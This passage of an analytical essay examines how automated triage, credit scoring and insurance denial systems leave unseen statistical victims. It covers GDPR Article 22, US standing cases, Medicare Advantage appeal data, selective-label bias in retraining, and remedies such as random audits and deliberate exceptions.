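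The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, and 17% of 46 days is about a week. But a report that arrives 13 hours sooner is unlikely to bring a diagnosis forward by a week when patients then wait for a CT scan and a clinic appointment. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read the X-ray at once and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

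Even the 13 hours may overstate the gain. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from days with and without priority were probably waiting in the same queue. Flagged X-rays would then have overtaken some from the comparison group and lengthened that group's waits. This makes the null result for diagnosis more convincing, because the same overlap would have exaggerated any benefit to diagnosis.

### Radiologists who trust the software too much

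These calculations assume that a radiologist reads an unflagged scan as carefully as before, only later. If the absence of a flag makes radiologists less careful, a missed patient could lose far more than 2.7 minutes. If, in the example with 1,000 scans, a radiologist overlooks one urgent finding for this reason and it is discovered a day later, that patient loses 1,440 minutes, more than the other 45 gain between them.

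Woznitza and colleagues warn that too many false alarms may also make readers stop trusting the flags or become less alert to abnormalities on unflagged X-rays. When expert reviewers examined X-rays on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, they judged 11,284 flags for cloudy areas in the lung to be wrong and 7,931 to be right. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

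Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal but readers reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. For another 33, neither the software nor the readers found an abnormality, and the median was 177 days. When both found one, it was 38 days. These delays don't prove that the software made anyone careless, because faint tumors are hard for both software and people to see. The trial couldn't test for carelessness either, because readers could see the software's marks on every day of the study. A comparison with radiologists who work without the software could show whether they overlook fewer of the cancers that it misses.

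## Who can ask for a review, and how to count the people who never get one

Nobody tells a patient that triage software has left her scan unflagged, so she has nothing to contest. When a scoring model refuses a loan application, the applicant at least gets an answer, and in Europe she often has a legal right to question it. Such rights can correct individual mistakes, but they don't help people who never learn of a mistake or never complain. An institution that wants to count those people has to look for them.

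### A right that belongs to the person decided about

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 applies when such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as when a bank automatically refuses an online credit application. It also applies if a clerk approves every score without thinking. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

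In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sold scores to lenders but didn't grant or refuse loans itself. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau might have counted as deciding nothing, and the lender might have been unable to explain the score. In February 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they think this would reveal a trade secret, they must put that claim to a court or regulator.

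These rights belong to the person the decision is about. They don't protect a train passenger from a defendant whom a formula has wrongly cleared for release, or a patient who waits longer because software has moved other people's scans forward. Scan triage probably falls outside Article 22 anyway, because a radiologist reads each scan.

Unlike a right to contest a practice, which protects only those who use it, a prohibition also protects people who would never have asked for a review. An organisation that breaks a prohibition is in the wrong even if nobody complains. European data protection authorities have read Article 22 as a prohibition.

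The UK abandoned the general prohibition on significant automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Organisations there may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards, except when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The European Commission has proposed a similar change for the EU, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), which opposes it. In April, a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, because companies wouldn't have to show that only software could make the decision. Member states agreed a negotiating position in October, and talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

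### Why American courts ask who was injured

Anyone who sues in a US federal court must show an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and either actual or imminent. The Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", and judges defend the requirement mainly as a limit on their own power. They argue that elected politicians should decide on policies that affect everybody slightly, and that a court should step in only for someone with a personal stake.

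Statistical victims have trouble meeting this test. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), environmental groups challenged federal rules on small logging projects. The groups had hundreds of thousands of members, so some would almost certainly visit a forest that the rules affected. The Supreme Court still required the groups to name a member who would be harmed. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, pointing out that people can be sure snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing which towns will get it. Three years earlier, a federal appeals court had let a group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because an expert expected the rule to cause skin cancer in two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members.

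People who can be identified by name may still fail the legal test for a concrete injury. A credit bureau's software flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false match in their files, but the court held that a risk that never materialised was not a concrete injury.

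The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known case for such people in her 2000 article The Rights of Statistical People. Regulators who use cost-benefit analysis permit pollution that they expect to kill some of a factory's neighbors if preventing it is expensive enough, though no regulator would let the factory kill a particular neighbor because saving him cost too much. Heinzerling argued that those neighbors are real people and have rights even though nobody can name them yet.

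Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, such as Cass Sunstein, reply that regulators put a price on small reductions in risk, not on people, and that everyone accepts small risks for money or convenience. This is a better answer for a worker who takes a dangerous job at higher pay than for a neighbor who breathes the factory's smoke and gets nothing in return. A stronger reply is that an absolute right against any risk of death would forbid driving. Many defaults also have statistical victims on both sides. Heinzerling's principle applies equally to a child whom a hotline wrongly ignores and a child whom it wrongly investigates, so the agency still has to compare the two harms. Her argument shows that anonymity doesn't weaken a claim, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

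Stronger rights for individuals could also increase the bias towards identified people. Colombians can go to court to enforce a right to health, and Cohen (2018), in *On the Human Right to Health*, argues that this may have shifted spending towards identified patients. A judge who orders treatment for the patient in court doesn't hear from the people whose care will be cut to fund it.

### Appeals as a sample of mistakes

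Appeals can be a misleading measure of how well an institution's decisions are working, though institutions often use them that way. Medicare Advantage, a US program, shows how misleading they can be. Its private insurers cover older and disabled people, almost all of whom need the insurer's approval for some kinds of care. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the published figures don't separate those decisions from the ones people make.

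Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%) of the 52.8 million prior authorization requests they decided in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. If the other 3.6 million denials were wrong just as often, insurers left about 2.9 million mistakes uncorrected.

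The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used a more reliable method in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Experts checked the files for 250 denials drawn at random from one week in June 2019 and found that only 13% of the requests met Medicare's rules. That year, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals, so about 6% of all denials were overturned. If those were all mistakes, another 7% of denials were mistakes that nobody appealed. The error rate among unappealed denials would then be about 8%, about a tenth of the success rate among appeals.

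Applying the 13% to 2024 gives about 530,000 wrong denials, only 150,000 more than insurers reversed. The estimate of uncorrected mistakes therefore differs almost twentyfold between the appeals and the random sample. The sample is the better guide, though it was small and is now old. The two also measure slightly different things. As KFF notes, an appeal may succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse the original request.

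The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. In June 2024, people appealed 18% of denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. For long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals, about a third of patients appealed, and insurers reversed 36% and 43% of the appealed denials, respectively, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. As a share of all denials, reversals come to about 17% for nursing facilities and 12% to 14% for the hospitals, a much smaller gap than the one between the reversal rates on appeal.

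Reversal rates may also depend on who hears the next appeal. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which an independent body automatically reviews every denial that the insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to correct its mistakes first. A high reversal rate can therefore reflect better oversight.

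Like other complaints, appeals don't reveal mistakes in the patient's favor, such as any unnecessary care among the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full.

### How a lender can stay wrong for ever

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its records have selective labels. If the lender keeps retraining its software on those records, it can make a mistake permanent.

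Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so the lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. Among recent immigrants, 85% would repay, but the lender doesn't know this and begins with 20 trial loans to them. There is a 17% chance that 15 or fewer will be repaid. If so, the lender estimates a repayment rate of at most 75%, and its software starts refusing all recent immigrants. It then collects no more data about them, so every retraining gives the same estimate. If 1,000 of them apply each year, the lender turns away 850 people who would have repaid and gives up a profit of 250, and it can't see the loss in its records.

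The lender eventually corrects the opposite mistake. If only 75% of borrowers would repay but the first 20 happen to do better, the lender keeps lending, sees the defaults and stops.

A larger trial of 100 loans reduces the chance of wrongly shutting the group out to about 7%. But Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a trial of any size can fail for a group whose true value is close enough to the cutoff. In their example, the group makes up a tenth of all cases, and data on everyone else provide no information about it. The model has a fixed chance of starting out refusing the group and never changing, so the expected loss keeps growing with time. Because the group is close to the cutoff, the lender loses little on each refusal, but the applicant may lose a home or a business.

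Retraining can even strengthen a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The model starts by refusing one type, which makes up nine-tenths of the applicants. It has one adjustable number, and increasing it raises the accepted type's score and lowers the refused type's by the same amount. The lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, who all repay, so retraining pushes the number as high as it will go. The model ends up rating the refused applicants as the worst risks it can, although nobody has observed a default. If the lender had seen everyone's outcomes, retraining would have moved the number to zero, where the model accepts both types.

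The example is contrived, since a model that scored the two types separately would have left the refused type's score unchanged. But it shows that a perfect record among accepted applicants proves little about the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining with a range of plausible repayment rates for refused applicants and guarding against the worst case in that range. In lending simulations, this did almost as well as retraining with everybody's outcomes. The lender needs outside knowledge to narrow the range, because its refusals are consistent with any repayment rate from 0% to 100%.

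Hospitals' data often count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have heart disease, but doctors test enough men to find 80 cases and only enough women to find 40. Software trained on these records will estimate the risk at 8% for men and 4% for women. If doctors use it to decide whom to test, they will miss even more of the women with heart disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) reduces this bias by estimating how likely each patient was to get a test. The method can't help with kinds of patients that doctors never test.

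### Random checks of unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is to draw unflagged cases at random and review them as carefully as flagged ones. If 1 unflagged case in 1,000 is an error, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is 0.999 to the power *n*, so an agency needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number is nearly the same whether the agency handles 100,000 cases or ten million. A sample of 250, like the inspector general's, would include at least one such error only 22% of the time.

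Measuring the rate takes more work than finding one error. At a true rate of 2 in 1,000, 3,000 checks would turn up six errors on average, but they would turn up three or fewer about 15% of the time and make the problem look half as big. To estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half its value, an agency needs roughly

1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005² ≈ 15,400 checks.

At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours and 15,400 take about 2,600, or a year and a half of one person's work. An agency can save time by concentrating on cases just below the decision threshold. If the tenth of cases nearest the threshold contains 80% of the errors, the error rate there is 8 in 1,000, and 373 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding an error. But the agency should still check some cases with very low scores, to find people whose danger the formula can't detect.

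Reviewers make mistakes too. If they mistake 1% of sound decisions for errors, 3,000 checks will flag about 30 sound decisions and three real errors. A second reviewer should therefore examine every suspected error without knowing what the first concluded.

The best objection to random checks is that some of them do harm. A child-protection agency can't be sure it was right to dismiss a report without investigating, and sending investigators to 3,000 families to find three children in danger would impose the burden it had tried to avoid. Rereading the files is less intrusive but finds only the mistakes that the files reveal, and no file shows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Random checks work best for scans and insurance denials, where a careful reader can often recognize a mistake without disturbing anyone.

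### Exceptions made on purpose

An institution that can learn the outcome only by departing from its default can make a few deliberate exceptions. The lender that has shut out recent immigrants could offer them another 20 loans. On average, 17 borrowers would repay, bringing the total to 32 out of 40 and the lender's estimate back to 80%. If their true repayment rate were only 60%, the new loans would lose a total of 20, which is small compared with the profit of 250 a year that the lender might recover.

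An early version of this idea, "apple tasting", randomly approves some cases that would otherwise be refused, and does so less often over time. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filters in which it did worse than learning from the accepted messages alone. Their own method instead approves a case if the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty is above the cutoff, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate. An applicant from an unfamiliar group is therefore more likely to be approved until the lender has more data.

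Lenders may still refuse to try it if they expect heavy losses in the first year. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, deal with this by capping the expected share of bad approvals in every round. In tests on income and credit data, their exceptions helped find more of the good applicants in every group but slightly reduced overall performance.

The most serious objection is that deliberate exceptions create identified victims of their own. Suppose the agency leaves 1,000 cases with an 11% risk alone to see what happens. A missed case is again nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 10% and the agency would normally act on all of them. If acting would always have worked, 110 people come to harm that the agency could have prevented, and 890 are spared a needless intervention. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the exceptions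 add 990 units and avoid 890, a net increase of only 100. But the 110 can all say that the agency exposed them to danger as an experiment, while the 890 will probably never know that they benefited.

A small net harm is a good defense only if the same person faces both errors. A patient with an 11% risk gives up very little by going untreated, so a doctor could honestly offer the choice, much as in a clinical trial. But if a court releases a dangerous defendant to improve its data and he harms someone, it can't tell the victim that release was almost as good for her as detention. Agencies should therefore make exceptions only close to the threshold, ask for consent where they can, and publish the rule beforehand. If an exception could lead to a stranger's death, they should look for another way to learn.

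### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Human reviewers already disagree, so researchers can compare lenient reviewers with strict ones, as they did with New York's bail judges, without creating new exceptions. This takes little work, since the agency only has to assign cases at random and keep good records.

Differences between institutions are a poor substitute for random assignment. Medicare Advantage insurers' denial rates in 2024 ranged from 4.2% to 12.8%, but the insurers have different patients and require approval for different services. Elevance, which had the lowest rate, received three requests per patient, while UnitedHealth Group, which had the highest, received one. An insurer that requires approval for many routine treatments will have a low denial rate even if it is strict about the expensive ones.

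Comparing reviewers gives no information about cases that all of them refuse. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest treating such agreement as evidence. They identified reports to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline that staff would almost certainly dismiss, and trained a model as if the children in those reports were safe. This made little difference to the model's measured accuracy, because few reports were that clear-cut. The method is also risky, since the screeners' agreement may come from a shared blind spot.

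Automation makes the comparison harder because software with a fixed threshold treats similar cases alike, which removes the disagreements that researchers need. An agency could preserve some of them by randomly assigning its offices slightly different thresholds. This would be a form of deliberate exception, so it should stay within the same limits as the others.

### Records that cover everyone

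Sometimes another institution records the outcome whatever the agency decided. Researchers have used hospital records to see what happened to children whether or not an agency had removed them from home. A lender could ask a credit bureau whether the applicants it refused later repaid loans from other lenders. The UK's transplant waiting list could show what happened to patients who waited longer because others had won appeals.

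Nobody has to take an extra risk to produce these data. The main burden is matching records and protecting people's privacy. Families who already object to how much an agency knows about them may not want it to see their hospital visits as well. A sensible compromise is to let independent researchers match the records and give the agency only totals.

A better objection is that records may look complete when they aren't. A hospital records a child's injury only if somebody brings the child in, and heart disease only in patients whom doctors test. Refused applicants who found another lender may be better risks than those who found none. Researchers can limit the problem by choosing outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as deaths and emergency operations, but these are rare and leave out most of the harm.

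### Publishing the harm on both sides

Before it adopts a default, an agency could also publish how many missed cases and false alarms it expects, with a range for each, and then update the figures from its checks. Officials would have to state how many more people would bear a needless burden if they lowered the threshold after a tragedy, or how many more would come to harm if they raised it. The estimate doesn't have to put a price on a life, so Heinzerling's complaint about cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to it.

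Agencies have reasons to resist publishing such predictions. If a child dies, a lawyer can cite the document in which officials predicted that some children would die. But the prediction would be true even if it were not published, and a document that also counts the families the default spared gives officials a defense they otherwise lack.

A more serious worry is that the figures will be so uncertain that officials can choose whichever suits them, as the Medicare estimates of 150,000 and 2.9 million suggest. Better data would reduce that freedom. KFF points out that insurers now have to publish percentages but not the number of requests or appeals behind them. According to Henry, the inspector general recommended in June that Medicare's administrators regularly collect a record of every request. With those records, they could estimate an error rate of about 13% to within 1.2 percentage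 points from a random sample of 3,000 denials, fewer than one in a thousand of a year's total.
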